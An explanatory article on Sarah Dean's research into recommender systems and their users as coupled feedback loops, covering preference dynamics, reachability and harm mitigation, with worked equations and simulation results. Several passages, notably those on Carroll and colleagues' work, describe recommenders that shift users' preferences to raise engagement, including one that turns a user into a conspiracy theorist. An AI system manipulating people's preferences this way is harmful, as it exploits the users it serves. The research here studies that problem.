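# Sarah Dean's research on machine learning in societal feedback loops

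## What Dean's research agenda proposes and the control theory behind it

Sarah Dean, an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell University, studies machine learning systems that change the people and surroundings they learn from. Her main example is the recommender system, the software that picks which videos, songs, articles or products a person sees on an online platform. A recommender learns from what its users click and watch, but its recommendations can also change their tastes, which changes the data it learns from next. Dean treats the recommender and its users as one dynamical system, a model of how a quantity changes over time in response to inputs, and applies control theory, the mathematics of steering such systems. Engineers use control theory for thermostats, aircraft and power grids.

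### From robots to recommenders

Dean worked on automatic control before she turned to recommender systems. She studied electrical engineering and mathematics at the University of Pennsylvania, then earned a doctorate at Berkeley under Ben Recht. Part I of her thesis, *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, concerns automatic control where the designer knows the form of the dynamics but not all the parameters. She analyses a procedure that estimates the unknown parameters from data by least squares and then designs a controller that tolerates the estimation error. She proves that the resulting controller is safe and that its performance stays within a bounded distance of the best possible.

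Part II of the thesis adds people to the feedback loop. Dean drops optimal control there because the relevant quantities are hard to measure, people are only partly predictable, and human values do not translate into one definite mathematical objective. She takes on the smaller task of working out how a simple decision rule affects people one step later. Dean (2021), a talk with the same title as the thesis, connects the two halves through reachability, the question of which states inputs can drive a system into. For example, a robot is safe if no input can drive it into a collision, and a recommender permits discovery if its user can drive it towards new content.

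After a postdoctoral post at the University of Washington, she moved to Cornell, where she has continued both lines of research. ML Anthology's list *Dean, Sarah* includes a 2025 paper on identifying partially observed dynamical systems and another from that year on policies for platforms that users and creators can leave. In 2024 she became a fellow of AI2050, a programme of the funder Schmidt Sciences. According to Schmidt Sciences' profile *Sarah Dean*, her project will combine control theory with causal inference, the statistics of telling causes from correlations, to anticipate, detect and intervene on harms such as addiction and radicalization. Causal inference matters here because a log of extreme videos looks much the same whether the recommender led the user to them or the user went looking.

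Harm to individual users is one of three levels of the problem that Dean distinguished in *User Dynamics in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2024 talk at an ICML workshop. The levels are the users who consume content, the creators who produce it, and the learning-based services that deliver it and compete for the same people.

Dean has become less cautious since her thesis. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) treat the design of a recommender as a control problem with long-term objectives, and they urge control engineers to work on it. They also concede that the field has few validated models of how users respond and little data that follows the same people over time. Similar obstacles led Dean to set optimal control aside in her thesis, but she now thinks the work should go ahead despite them.

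### A recommender in the language of control

Most modern recommenders represent each user by a preference vector, a list of numbers that stands for the user's tastes, and each item by another vector of the same length. In the classic version, matrix factorization, the length is typically between 20 and 100. The predicted affinity of user *u* for item *i* is the inner product of the two vectors, *s(u,i) = p_u · q_i*, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, if the vectors have one entry for comedy and one for horror, a user at (0.9, −0.4) has an affinity of 0.68 for a film at (0.8, 0.1) and of −0.27 for a film at (0.1, 0.9), so the first film ranks higher. In practice, the software infers the vectors from past behaviour, and nobody labels the entries in advance. Large platforms now compute the vectors with neural networks, but the final comparison is usually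 still an inner product.

The standard approach treats the preference vector *p_u* as fixed, so more data gives a better estimate of it. Dean lets it change over time by treating it as a state, the internal quantity that a dynamical system carries from one step to the next. Recommendations are inputs to that state, and clicks or minutes watched are outputs, which the platform can observe. A feedback loop exists when outputs change later inputs.

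De Pasquale and colleagues give a small example with a single number in place of a vector. A user's opinion *x* lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation with stance *r* pulls the opinion towards itself:

*x_{t+1} = (1 − α)x_t + αr_t*

The platform's policy, its rule for choosing what to show, is to match the side the user already leans towards. It shows *r* = 1 if *x* is above 0.5 and *r* = 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, an opinion of 0.6 moves to 0.64, then to 0.676, and on towards 1, while an opinion of 0.4 drifts towards 0. Even two users who start at 0.49 and 0.51 end up at opposite extremes. Both extremes are fixed points, states that the dynamics leave unchanged. They are also stable, so a user whom an outside event moves from 1 to 0.9 will return to 1.

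If the platform now shows a random item with probability ε, the average stance of the items shown to a user above 0.5 falls from 1 to 1 − ε/2. At ε = 0.2, the user's opinion is therefore pulled towards 0.9 and fluctuates around it. In 200 simulation runs with 100 users each, De Pasquale and colleagues found that raising ε lowered both polarization and engagement. The drop in engagement follows from the assumption that people engage only with content they agree with, though the researchers acknowledge that people also engage with content that enrages them.

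A less crude controller measures how far the system is from a target and corrects in proportion. Suppose a platform wants a group of items to receive 100 units of exposure over ten days, and after five days the group has had 30, where an even pace would give 50. The controller adds a bonus proportional to the shortfall of 20 to the score of every item in the group, then ranks as usual. This is useful because the platform need not meet the target every day. Sports coverage, for example, can get its exposure at the weekend, when sports readers visit. This loop runs within seconds. Choosing the target is a slower problem, because users' opinions and creators' decisions to stay or leave take weeks or months to respond.

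### Formal interaction models

Dean's general statement of the agenda is a position paper, a preprint of April 2024 that appeared in the journal TMLR in 2025. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, call for formal interaction models, by which they mean mathematical models of how an AI system changes people's internal states and how those people change the system. Each party has a state *x*, an input *u*, an output *y* and a disturbance *w* for whatever the model leaves out. Two equations tie them together:

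*x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)*

*y_t = g(x_t, u_t, w_t)*

The function *f* gives the next state, and *g* gives what an observer can measure. One such pair describes the AI system and another describes each person. They are coupled because the AI system's output at time *t* is every person's input, and everyone's outputs together form the AI system's next input. Creators can be described the same way, with a decision about what to make as the state and an upload as the output.

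In these models, unlike in much of the older work on feedback loops, the person's state has to respond to what the AI system does. This condition excludes simulations in which a recommender keeps revising its estimate of fixed tastes, even though they contain a feedback loop. It also excludes models that describe only a population, such as performative prediction, in which deploying a predictor shifts the distribution of the data it predicts.

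The position paper's own illustration is a model of boredom. A user has an attention span *x*, which fades by half at each step and which good videos replenish. Watch time depends on both attention and the quality *q* of the video:

*x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + q_t*

*y_t = q_t x_t*

If quality is held at 1, attention settles where *x = 0.5x + 1*, which is at 2, and watch time also settles at 2. This fixed point is stable because any deviation from it halves at every step. If quality then drops to 0.5, attention is still 2 at first, so watch time falls to 1. Attention then falls to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 on its way to 1, and watch time falls through 0.75 and 0.625 on its way to 0.5. A test that stops after one step would measure a loss of half, although the eventual loss is three quarters. In general, watch time is proportional to quality immediately after a change, but it eventually settles at 2*q*²,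 which is proportional to the square of quality.

The example also shows why regret must be defined carefully in a feedback loop. Regret is the total reward a policy loses compared with the best benchmark. If quality 1 is the best the platform can supply, the low-quality policy loses 1 in the first step, 1.25 in the second, and eventually close to 1.5 per step, or about 14 over ten steps. An analyst could instead compare each video with what a better one would have earned from the user in their current state. By that count, the loss per step shrinks from 1 to 0.5, but only because the low-quality policy has bored the user and so reduced the attention that a better policy would have used.

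All of this follows from a coefficient of 0.5, which is an illustrative value in the position paper. Real users may recover faster or slower, or leave. The platform in the model can calculate attention by dividing watch time by quality, but no actual platform has a known value for quality.

Dean and colleagues see four uses for models of this kind. The first is to specify the user's response fully enough to simulate it, so that engineers can train or test a recommender against users who change. The second is to monitor real interactions, using them to estimate the model's parameters and learn how strongly users respond and which users respond most. Their examples include a large field experiment in Kenya, in which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured what it costs people to manipulate an algorithm's inputs. Monitoring can also reveal that a model's assumptions are wrong, as when Leqi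 and colleagues tested the common assumption that a user's reward from a given type of content stays fixed and found that it did not hold. The third use is to anticipate what a different algorithm would do before anyone deploys it. The fourth is to control the outcome, either by supplying a better quantity to optimise or by pointing to a remedy elsewhere.

The right model depends on its use, and the position paper compares models along four axes: style, granularity, mathematical complexity and measurability. Style is the discipline that supplies the mathematics, such as game theory or nonlinear dynamics. Granularity is how fully the equations specify the behaviour. A simulator needs granularity because it cannot simulate a user whose behaviour is only partly specified. Monitoring needs observable quantities. For anticipation, the four co-authors put simplicity first, since a small model makes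 it easier to see what drives an effect. For control, a simple model permits proofs and a measurable one permits optimisation, but an intervention tuned to exact equations can fail if the equations are wrong.

When Dean and colleagues used this scheme to classify the literature on content recommendation, they found that nearly all of it deals with anticipating or controlling interactions, and little with specifying them realistically or monitoring them. This is uncomfortable for the agenda because it means researchers are designing interventions based on response functions that hardly anyone has estimated. Dean and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a split between the people who write formal models and the people who build simulators and recommenders. They also found that models of users mostly use nonlinear dynamics and models of creators mostly use game theory, with little work combining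 the two.

Researchers outside Dean's group have continued work on the specifying side. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Moro (2026) simulated recommendations for places to eat over the long run, using detailed mobility data from four American metropolitan areas. Under every algorithm, at least a fifth of venues stopped receiving visits, and more than half of that loss came from retraining the algorithm on visits it had influenced. The most accurate algorithm left people 15 to 21 per cent more segregated by income than they actually are. The usual test, accuracy on past visits, cannot detect either effect. The residents who follow the recommendations are simulated, so the percentages come from a model with realistic starting data, not from observations of a city.

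### Two earlier steps: lending and reachability

Dean's concern with what happens after a decision dates from her doctoral years. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studied a bank that lends to people above some credit score, where repaying raises the borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. The paper tracked the expected change in a disadvantaged group's average score. If repayment adds 1 point and default subtracts 2, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only when the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it profits only when that chance is above four fifths. A bank that maximises profit will therefore refuse some people whom a loan would help, and a rule that makes it lend more helps the group at first. But once the bank is lending to people whose chance of repayment is below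 two thirds, each further loan lowers the group's expected average, and enough of these loans leave the group worse off than before. Liu and colleagues proved that two well-known fairness rules, equal lending rates across groups and equal lending rates among those who would repay, can each cause this harm, especially when the group is a small part of the population. Profit maximisation alone cannot, provided that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to benefit from a loan than the borrower does. Experiments with FICO credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory. The fairness rules do harm in a narrower range of cases when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, so the result is not a general case against them. The model also covers only one step of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average.

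The second step was to study recommendation without modelling user behaviour. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, calculated the highest probability of being recommended a given item that a user could achieve through the ratings the interface lets them set or change. If this probability is low, the system's design is limiting access, whatever the user does. In an audit on a million film ratings, a recommender that compares similar items favoured films with high average ratings even in the best case (a rank correlation of 0.94 between rating and availability, against 0.95 by default). With matrix factorization the correlation dropped from 0.87 to 0.57, so users could in principle undo much of the bias. Curmei and colleagues also proved that items can be made reachable without reducing accuracy. An item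 is unreachable when its vector lies in among the others, because some other item then always scores higher. Their construction adds one entry to every item vector so that all of them lie on the surface of a sphere, where each item scores highest for some user vector. The new entry is zero for every user, so current predictions do not change. The proof assumes that users can rate enough varied items and give ratings of any size, but real users are limited to five stars, and few would rate films strategically to get a particular one recommended.

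### Remedies outside the algorithm

Reachability depends on the interface as well as the model, because the interface determines which actions a user can take. In the film audit, letting users set more ratings improved access at every level of randomness that Curmei and colleagues tried. In the position paper, Dean and colleagues write that some harms may be intractable through algorithm design alone, and that a platform may have no incentive to address others. A formal model can then show where to interrupt the loop by other means, such as a change to the interface or a public policy.

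Platforms have begun to add such channels. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes controls Meta announced for Facebook in October 2026 that let users state their interests in their own words. Instagram and TikTok offer controls by topic. In control terms, these give users a second input besides their behaviour. However, Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals, and Trattner worries about what happens when the two conflict, such as when someone asks for less news about an illness and then watches the next video about it to the end. Unless the instruction carries lasting weight, the old feedback loop can resume, with each video watched leading to more on the same topic.

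On the policy side, Dean helped propose a form of documentation called reward reports. The 2022 white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. According to co-author Nathan Lambert's Interconnects post *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, the paper was a project of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and GEESE, a student group that Dean co-founded. Developers already publish "model cards" and "datasheets", which describe a trained model or a dataset. In the workshop paper *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues object that these documents reflect a static view of machine learning and don't examine feedback and performance after deployment.

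A Reward Report is meant to be a living document. It sets out the designers' choices and the conditions under which they must revise the report, once evaluation after deployment reveals something new about the system, its surroundings or how the two interact. For the boredom recommender, the report would record that the designers chose watch time as the reward and expected attention to hold steady, and it would specify the decline in watch time that would make them reconsider that choice. Detecting the decline requires someone to keep measuring watch time for longer than the single step in which half of it disappears.

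## How recommendations change a user's preferences

In the one-number example from De Pasquale and colleagues, every recommendation pulled the user's opinion towards itself. Dean's own model, from *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022), uses a full preference vector that moves towards content the user likes and away from content the user dislikes, a tendency called biased assimilation. Hązła and colleagues had proposed the same update in 2019 to explain how a population polarizes when everybody sees the same content. Dean and Morgenstern studied what happens when each user gets a personal selection.

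### One item, repeated

The preference vector *p* and every item vector *q* have length 1, so each is simply a direction. The affinity *p·q* is then the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and −1 for complete dislike. A recommendation changes the user in two steps:

*p̃ = p + η(p·q)q*

*p_next = p̃ / ‖p̃‖*

The first step adds a multiple of the item's vector, in proportion to the affinity. If the affinity is negative, the added vector points away from the item. The step size *η* sets how impressionable the user is. The second step rescales the result to length 1.

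Suppose the platform shows the same item every time. The user's vector has a part along *q* and a part at right angles to it. Each update multiplies the part along *q* by 1 + *η* and leaves the other part alone, and rescaling does not affect their ratio. The right-angle part therefore shrinks, relative to the part along *q*, by a factor of 1 + *η* per recommendation. The square of that ratio equals (*p·q*)^−2 − 1, which gives the recursion in the paper's proof:

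*(p_t·q)^−2 − 1 = (1 + η)^−2t × [(p_0·q)^−2 − 1]*

(The proposition itself has an exponent of −*t*, which does not match its proof.)

If *η* = 0.1 and a user starts out almost indifferent, with an affinity of 0.1, the bracket starts at 99. After 24 recommendations, the left side has fallen to about 1.02 and the affinity has risen to 0.70. After 48, the affinity is 0.995, so the user's taste nearly matches the item. A user who starts at −0.1 moves just as far in the other direction, reaching −0.995 after 48 recommendations. A user at exactly zero stays there unless something changes the affinity, even slightly.

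### High ratings and mode collapse

In this model, a platform can get high ratings by repeatedly recommending any item the user likes even slightly. Dean and Morgenstern define regret as the total shortfall from an affinity of 1 in every round. The shortfalls eventually shrink geometrically, so regret stays below a constant. In the example, it totals about 18, however long the user stays. The proof gives a much looser bound of about 570, which also does not grow with time. A better-matched item would only lower the constant.

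A platform that does not know what the user likes can find out with a short trial. It needs two items that point in roughly opposite directions, one that the user likes and one that the user dislikes. It picks one at random, shows it for a trial period and adds up the noisy ratings. If the total is positive, it keeps showing that item, and otherwise it switches permanently to the other. The trial must last for a number of rounds proportional to log *T*, where *T* is the total number of rounds, and the expected regret grows at the same slow rate. Picking the disliked item first does limited damage, because it pushes the user's preferences away from that item and never turns them against the other one. The recommender therefore gets nearly perfect ratings in the long run after learning only which of the two items the user likes.

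Personalized recommendations can reduce the variety of tastes in a population. If a thousand users have tastes spread evenly around a circle, and a platform with eight evenly spaced items always shows each user the nearest one, everyone starts within 22.5 degrees of an item and ends up with tastes that match it. A thousand different tastes become eight. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse, and how much variety remains depends on the catalogue. The effect is local, unlike the global polarization in the earlier work on shared content, where the whole population moves to two opposite poles. Under mode collapse, users with similar tastes lose their differences, but users who were far apart can stay far apart.

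### Keeping preferences where they began

Because affinity is so easy to achieve, Dean and Morgenstern propose another goal, non-manipulation. They score a policy by *p_t·p_0*, the match between the user's current and initial preferences.

Always showing the closest item fails by this measure unless that item matches the user exactly, because the regret grows in proportion to time. If the closest item starts 30 degrees away, the user converges to it, and each later round adds 1 − cos 30°, or about 0.13, to the regret.

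A random mixture can succeed because pulls in different directions can cancel. If the platform draws items at random with fixed probabilities, the average update multiplies the preference vector by *I + ηΣ*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *Σ* is the average of *qqᵀ* over the items. Repeatedly multiplying by this matrix turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, its dominant eigenvector. So the platform has to choose probabilities that make the user's initial taste the dominant eigenvector of *Σ*. The estimate in Oja's method, an algorithm for finding the main direction of variation in a stream of data, evolves in the same way, and Dean and Morgenstern take their convergence theorem from the literature on that method.

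Recommendations balanced around a user's taste can still drive the user away from it if the items are too far from that taste. If two items are equally likely to be shown and lie at the same angle on either side of the taste, the eigenvalue along the taste is the squared cosine of the angle, and the eigenvalue across it is the squared sine. At 30 degrees these are 0.75 and 0.25, so the average pull brings a user who has strayed back to the original taste. At 60 degrees they are 0.25 and 0.75, and the user is driven towards a right angle to the original taste. This happens because the two items are now 120 degrees apart, so a user who drifts close to one comes to dislike the other, and each showing of the disliked item pushes them further from where they started.

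The catalogue must contain items that can be combined, with positive weights, to give the user's initial taste (a disliked item counts as its opposite), without too much weight on items far from that taste. When suitable recommendation probabilities exist, solving a convex optimisation problem finds the ones that keep the taste most stable. The regret guarantee also requires that no two items in the mixture point away from each other.

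Preferences must also become harder to change over time, with a step size that falls as *η/(t + s)* for some constant *s*. With a constant step size, preferences never settle. In the 30-degree example with *η* = 0.1, the first recommendation turns the user's preferences by 2.3 degrees, and later ones keep moving them. If the step size shrinks and the starting point matches the target, regret grows only as log *T*.

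The theorem may require very small step sizes, though. It depends on a number that the paper shows only to be at most 175, and at that value the two-item example would need a first step size below one in a million. A user whose preferences changed that slowly would have little need of protection. The guarantee is probably conservative, since Dean and Morgenstern say that some of the conditions can be relaxed, and they plot 100 simulated runs to illustrate the convergence.

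### Measuring a taste that moves

To preserve a user's initial taste, a platform has to know it. But the platform observes only ratings, and each recommendation that produces a rating also shifts the user's taste. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the recommended items span the whole space of vectors, a noiseless sequence of ratings distinguishes the true initial taste from all others near it. With vectors of 20 to 100 entries, this takes at least 20 to 100 varied items. The result assumes a known step size, and the paper leaves the estimation procedure and the treatment of noise to future work.

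Dean's group has since taken on the case where the dynamics are unknown too, with a simpler model of the state:

*x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t*

*y_t = u_tᵀCx_t + z_t*

Here *x* is the hidden state, *u* is the item, *y* is the rating, and *w* and *z* are noise. The matrix *A* determines how the current state affects the next one, and *B* determines how an item shifts the state. Like affinity, the rating is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the item and in the state separately. Unlike in the 2022 model, an item's effect on the state does not depend on whether the user likes the item.

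Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, show how to learn such a system from one run of inputs and outputs. They regress each output on products of the current input with earlier ones. This estimates how much an item recommended several steps ago affects the rating of the current item, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the length of the run. Their introduction gives preference shifts caused by recommendations as an example of a measurement that alters what it measures.

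*Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that also names personalized recommendation and online advertising in its first sentence, treats the same model as a bandit problem, in which a learner must choose repeatedly and sees only the reward of what it chose. The paper's algorithm acts at random for *H* of the *T* total rounds, estimates the dynamics, and then commits to a planned sequence of actions for the rest. Exploration adds regret of order *H*, and the estimation error, of order 1/√*H*, adds about *T*/√*H* over the remaining rounds. The two balance when *H* is of order *T*^(2/3), so the total regret is also of that order, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, a run of a million rounds would need about ten thousand random ones.

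This is far worse than the constant regret of the 2022 result, but the problem is harder. The state fades when nothing sustains it, and the best plan may give up reward now to move the state to where later rewards are higher. Finding that plan is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Choi and colleagues use an approximation that came very close to the optimum on instances small enough to check by brute force. All the tests use synthetic data. The benchmark is the best sequence fixed in advance, which is weaker than a policy that reacts to ratings, and the actions are arbitrary strings of +1 and −1, which a platform with a fixed catalogue could not always supply. The objective also conflicts with the stationarity goal, because it favors steering the state whenever that increases total reward.

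Policies that do react to ratings are harder to design because a recommendation can also affect how informative the rating is. For standard linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, engineers rely on the separation principle, which means estimating the state as well as possible and then acting as if the estimate were true. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* that this is no longer optimal when the input also determines how informative the measurement is. In a one-dimensional version, the sensor reads (*C*₀ + *C*₁*u*)*x* plus noise, so an input of −*C*₀/*C*₁ leaves only noise, and the standard controller may choose that input. With the values from their scalar experiment, moving the input 0.2 away from that point in either direction increases the control cost by about 0.10 but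 reduces the cost of uncertainty at the next step by about 0.55.

They also simulated a system of position and velocity, in which the standard controller's inputs shrank towards zero near the end of the run and the state estimate became inaccurate. Their examples of measurements that disturb what is being measured come from circuits, robotics and quantum physics, and they do not mention recommendation. The analogue would be a recommender whose choices vary so little that the ratings no longer reveal whether the user's preferences have changed, but none of these papers shows that this happens on a platform.

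### Whether initial preferences deserve protection

People also change their minds for good reasons, and a policy that holds their preferences at *p_0* prevents those changes too. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) call initial preferences a "very crude" standard of safety and say that nobody wants a system that actively keeps users static. They add a second standard, the "natural" shifts that a user would undergo with a random recommender, which stands in for having no recommender.

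In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but its choices scored −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences and −1.09 when judged by the preferences they would have developed naturally. Training it on all three measures lowered engagement by about 30 per cent, to 5.28, and raised the other two scores to 6.21 and 4.57. The researchers had designed the environment so that manipulating users would increase engagement, which may not be true of real settings.

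If biased assimilation is right, the random baseline also has a problem. By Dean and Morgenstern's convergence result, a random feed polarizes users by drawing them towards the dominant direction of the catalogue or its opposite, so using it as the baseline means labelling that polarization "natural".

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend this objection with an imaginary user, Bob, who does not want conspiracy content but would want it if he became a conspiracy theorist. A system that maximises his reward, judged by his preferences at each moment, will convert him, because it loses 100 in reward once at the start and gains 100 at every later step. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents that. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system meets him, the same rule makes it show him conspiracy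 content forever, which they call "reward lock-in". They compare eight ways of deciding whether Bob's earlier or later preferences count. Each one either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the system may do nothing.

Stationarity also has the lock-in problem. The vector *p_0* represents the user's preferences when the platform began measuring them, and another platform may have already shaped those preferences. Stationarity is a reasonable limit on how far a recommender may push people for its own ends, but it is much less convincing as an account of what is good for them.

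### Whether people change this way

Biased assimilation is one of several proposed rules for how a user's tastes respond to recommendations. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt et al., 2022), Mihaela Curmei, Dean's co-author on reachability, and three others turn three psychological effects into alternative rules. The first is mere exposure, the tendency to like what is familiar, which moves a user's preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards any item shown, whether or not the user likes it. In operant conditioning, the response depends on surprise, so users move towards content that beats their expectations and away from content that disappoints them. Hedonic adaptation returns preferences to a personal baseline whatever the platform does.

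The rules predict different outcomes even in simple cases. If someone who mildly dislikes sports is shown sports, their dislike grows under biased assimilation, but they become fonder of sports under mere exposure. Under pure hedonic adaptation, the recommendations make no difference, so a stationary policy has nothing to protect. When a favourite item is repeated, the user in Dean and Morgenstern's 2022 model likes it more and more. In the simulations of operant conditioning, the user comes to expect the item's quality, a small disappointment starts a decline, and the user loses interest in everything for a while. The 2022 model cannot produce this loss of interest because every preference vector has length 1. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that boredom works in the opposite direction to their feedback loop.

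Curmei and colleagues also argue that a model is unlikely to match real behaviour if people in it end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time. They apply this test to other researchers' models, but it also counts against Dean and Morgenstern's prediction for a repeated item, and against Curmei and colleagues' own version of mere exposure, which also converges to the repeated item. They do not test any of the three updates on data from a real platform, and say that the models need such validation before use.

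The choice of rule also matters for judging a varied feed. Under the mere-exposure rule, Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. It beat a standard randomized recommender on both engagement and diversity by pushing the user's tastes in circles. So a high diversity score is not evidence that a platform leaves preferences alone. Dean and Morgenstern's mixtures work because they are centred on the user's initial taste.

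Laboratory studies find that exposure changes liking. In one that Curmei and colleagues review, participants saw pictures of invented products in different proportions, and each extra exposure raised a shape's attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the exposure was conspicuous, the gain was only 0.03. Repetition can also reduce liking. Listeners rated a song 15 points lower out of 100 after a minute than after ten seconds. These experiments mostly last seconds or minutes, and they do not measure *η* for a feed that someone opens every day.

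The speed of the process depends on *η*. Raising an affinity from 0.1 to 0.7 takes 24 recommendations at *η* = 0.1, about 230 at 0.01 and about 2,300 at 0.001. On a short-video app, that could mean anywhere from an evening to several months. Estimating *η* would take experiments that randomize what people see and then follow their tastes long enough to tell a lasting change from a passing mood.

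## Reducing harm when preferences respond to recommendations

Platforms often deal with harmful content by keeping it out of their recommendations. Users can still reach it in other ways, such as a search or a friend's link, and the platform's recommendations affect how often they do. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Dean and colleagues, 2024) models this indirect harm. Earlier research at Meta (Facebook, 2021) dealt with direct exposure. It reported that a recommender can amplify some users' preferences, and that safeguards could prevent exposure to problematic content while improving the overall user experience.

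### Harm after a rejected recommendation

In the model, the platform shows *k* harmless items at each step. The user either picks one of them or rejects them all and chooses from the whole catalogue, harmful items included. Each item has a positive score, the exponential of its affinity with the user, and higher-scoring items are more likely to be chosen. The two probabilities that matter are:

*P(click) = S / (S + c)*

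*P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × h*

*S* is the total score of the recommended items, and *c* is a constant that sets how readily the user looks elsewhere. The harmful share *h* is the fraction of the catalogue's total score that comes from harmful items. Suppose *c* = 1 and *h* = 0.2. If *S* = 4, the click probability is 0.8 and the harm probability is (1 − 0.8) × 0.2 = 0.04. If *S* = 1, the click probability falls to 0.5 and the harm probability rises to 0.1. Low-scoring recommendations therefore make harm more likely, even when every recommended item is harmless.

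The platform maximises the click probability minus *λ* times the harm probability, where *λ* sets how much harm counts against clicks. Substituting the second formula into this objective gives (1 + *λh*) × *P(click)* − *λh*. If the user's preferences are fixed, the platform cannot change *h*, so the objective rises with the click probability whatever the value of *λ*. The best policy is then to show the *k* harmless items with the highest scores, even if *λ* is zero and the platform counts only clicks.

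### When recommendations change the harmful share

This agreement no longer holds when preferences respond to what the user consumes. Chee and colleagues use attraction dynamics, in which each item consumed pulls the user's preference vector towards its own. Unlike in Dean and Morgenstern's model, no item pushes the user away. Harmful items that the user finds elsewhere also pull, so someone who finds harmful content once becomes more likely to choose it again. The strength of the pull may differ between harmful and harmless items. Because the user's choices are random, Chee and colleagues look for a fixed point of the average movement, where preferences settle under a given policy.

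In an invented example, film A scores 4 and film B scores 3. Neither is harmful, but A's vector lies close to those of some harmful films. With *c* = 1 and *h* fixed at 0.2, A gives more clicks than B (0.8 against 0.75) and less harm (0.04 against 0.05). Now suppose that repeatedly showing A raises the harmful share to 0.25, while repeatedly showing B lowers it to 0.12. If the scores of A and B stay the same, harm settles at 0.05 under A and 0.03 under B. The platform should now choose B whenever *λ* is above 2.5.

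A platform can look for a good policy by alternating between two calculations. It finds the best policy for the user's current preferences, works out where preferences would settle under that policy, and repeats both steps with the new preferences. In the example, this procedure picks A in every round, since A still has the higher score after preferences have moved. The value of *λ* makes no difference, because each round solves the fixed-preference problem, which has the same answer for every *λ*.

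Chee and colleagues prove that alternation can therefore be arbitrarily bad, meaning that the gap in the weighted objective can grow without limit. At *λ* = 100, the objective is −4.2 under A and −2.25 under B, a gap of about 2. At *λ* = 1,000 the gap is about 20, and it keeps growing with *λ*. The harm itself need not get worse, and in this example it stays at 0.05 under A and 0.03 under B whatever the value of *λ*.

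Their alternative is a gradient method, which improves the policy in small steps and counts the effect of each step on the user's settled preferences. If *J* is the objective, *π* the policy and *u* the preference vector at the fixed point, the slope to follow is:

*dJ/dπ = ∂J/∂π + (∂J/∂u)(du/dπ)*

The first term is the immediate effect of recommending something different. The second is the effect of the change in preferences that follows, which alternation leaves out. To calculate *du/dπ*, write the fixed point as *u = F(u, π)*, where *F* gives the average next preference vector, and differentiate both sides:

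*du/dπ = (I − ∂F/∂u)⁻¹ ∂F/∂π*

The inverse matrix adds up the effects of all later rounds of the feedback loop. In the example, the method can detect that a little more of B lowers the harmful share. It isn't guaranteed to find a global optimum, so it may stop at a policy that is only better than similar ones.

### The film simulation

Chee and colleagues tested the policies in a semi-synthetic experiment, a simulation that starts from real data but follows an assumed model of behaviour. They took ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation service, for five genres, with 100 films and 100 users in each. A film counted as harmful if IMDb rated its content "Severe", the highest of four levels. They set *λ* to 100, so that one percentage point of harm outweighs any possible difference in clicks.

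For science fiction, the gradient policy had a click probability of 0.812 and a harm probability of 0.037. A static policy, which treats preferences as fixed, had a click probability of 0.749 and a harm probability of 0.054. Accounting for the dynamics cut harm by nearly a third and also raised clicks. The paper's headline gain of 77 per cent is much larger, but it is measured against random recommendations, which few platforms would consider using. In Fantasy, the gradient policy nearly ties with alternation and gets fewer clicks, although the paper describes the policy's advantage as holding in all genres.

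The averages for science fiction also suggest how the gradient policy reduces harm. Dividing harm by the probability of rejection gives the share of rejections that lead to harmful choices, which is about 0.215 under the static policy and 0.197 under the gradient policy. If that share had stayed at 0.215, the extra clicks alone would have reduced harm to about 0.040. On this rough calculation, about four fifths of the improvement comes from users rejecting fewer recommendations, and the rest from a change in what they choose after a rejection.

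The result depends heavily on the assumption that a user consumes exactly one item per step. Under this assumption, every accepted recommendation replaces a choice that could have been harmful. Recommendations would give much less protection to people who watch the recommended film and then look for something else.

A policy that accounts for the dynamics can also raise clicks by making users fonder of what it recommends. Carroll and colleagues penalised such shifts in their simulation, but the objective used here has no term for keeping preferences near where they began. Many people would accept some steering away from self-harm videos, but the same calculation also steers users towards whatever gets clicks. The platform also decides what counts as harm.

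### A filter that never fails and a user who settles down

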